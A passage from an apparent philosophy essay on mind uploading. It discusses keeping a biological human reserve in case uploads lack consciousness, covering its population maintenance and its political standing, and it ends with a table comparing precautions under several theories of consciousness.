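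The reserve would also have to maintain its population while its members were free to leave. A population with low child mortality needs about 2.1 children per woman to stay the same size. If a fifth of each generation uploaded before having children, the women who stayed would need about 2.6 each. The community could safely offer uploading to the dying, but a rule against leaving earlier would be hard to justify, particularly for children who never chose to serve as a safeguard for everyone else.

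Uploads might outcompete the reserve. Mandik argues that people who make many digital backups of themselves could be fitter in the Darwinian sense than more cautious people, whether or not the copies preserve what the originals care about. Agar doubts that uploads and biological humans could reach a stable political settlement. He reports that the sociologist James Hughes is more hopeful and thinks a democracy that treated all persons equally could hold together people with very different powers. Agar accepts that this might work if the gap in powers were moderate and fairly constant, but he expects it to keep widening.

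Even a secure reserve could have trouble recognising that something had gone wrong. Schneider and Mandik imagine people who refused enhancement living beside superintelligent beings who had accepted it. The enhanced beings say they have solved the mind-body problem and that the solution is obvious, but the unenhanced find it gibberish. The enhanced then beg them to enhance too. Similarly, biological people might be unable to check a proof from uploads that uploads were conscious, and they couldn't treat the uploads' confidence as evidence. The reserve would need its own scientists to study living brains and develop theories that biological people could understand.

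If these scientists did establish that the uploads felt nothing, the uploads would sincerely disagree, and they would see a demand to give up land and energy for biological children as an attack on living people. The reserve could repopulate the world only if it already controlled enough territory, food production and power, or if the uploads had agreed to return them on conditions set before the conversion, while biological people still had something to bargain with.

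The table compares how well each precaution would protect people from losing their experience under different theories of consciousness. Under functionalism, an accurate upload would be conscious even without these precautions, so the main remaining dangers are a faulty copy, mistreatment, and an upload that is a different person.

| Precaution | Functionalism | IIT | Moderate biological naturalism | Strict biological naturalism |
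|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual uploading | Helps with survival; unnecessary for experience | Helps if chips in the brain preserve its physical connections | Helps if the chips have the property that matters | Doesn't help |
| Keeping the living original | Helps if the copy is faulty | Protects the original, but not the upload | Protects the original, but not the upload | Protects the original, but not the upload |
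| Preserving the brain | Helps if the copy is faulty | Helps if someone revives it as living tissue | Helps if someone revives it as living tissue | Helps if someone revives it as living tissue |
| Sandberg's rule | Protects uploads from cruelty | Doesn't prevent the loss | Doesn't prevent the loss | Doesn't prevent the loss |
| Refusing to upload, with limited implants | Unnecessary; gives up the benefits | Helps if the implants leave the seat of experience alone | Helps if the implants leave the seat of experience alone | Helps if the implants leave the seat of experience alone |
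| Delaying mass uploading | Unnecessary; costs lives | Helps while it lasts | Helps while it lasts | Helps while it lasts |
| Chip test | Detects badly made chips | Can miss the loss | Can miss the loss | Can miss the loss |
| AI consciousness test | An accurate emulation passes | An accurate emulation passes even if it feels nothing | An accurate emulation passes even if it feels nothing | An accurate emulation passes even if it feels nothing |
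| Neuromorphic hardware | Unnecessary | Helps if its parts act on one another as neurons do | Helps if it has the property that matters | Doesn't help unless the hardware counts as alive |
| Biological population | Unnecessary | Keeps human experience going, but doesn't save those who uploaded | Keeps human experience going, but doesn't save those who uploaded | Keeps human experience going, but doesn't save those who uploaded |
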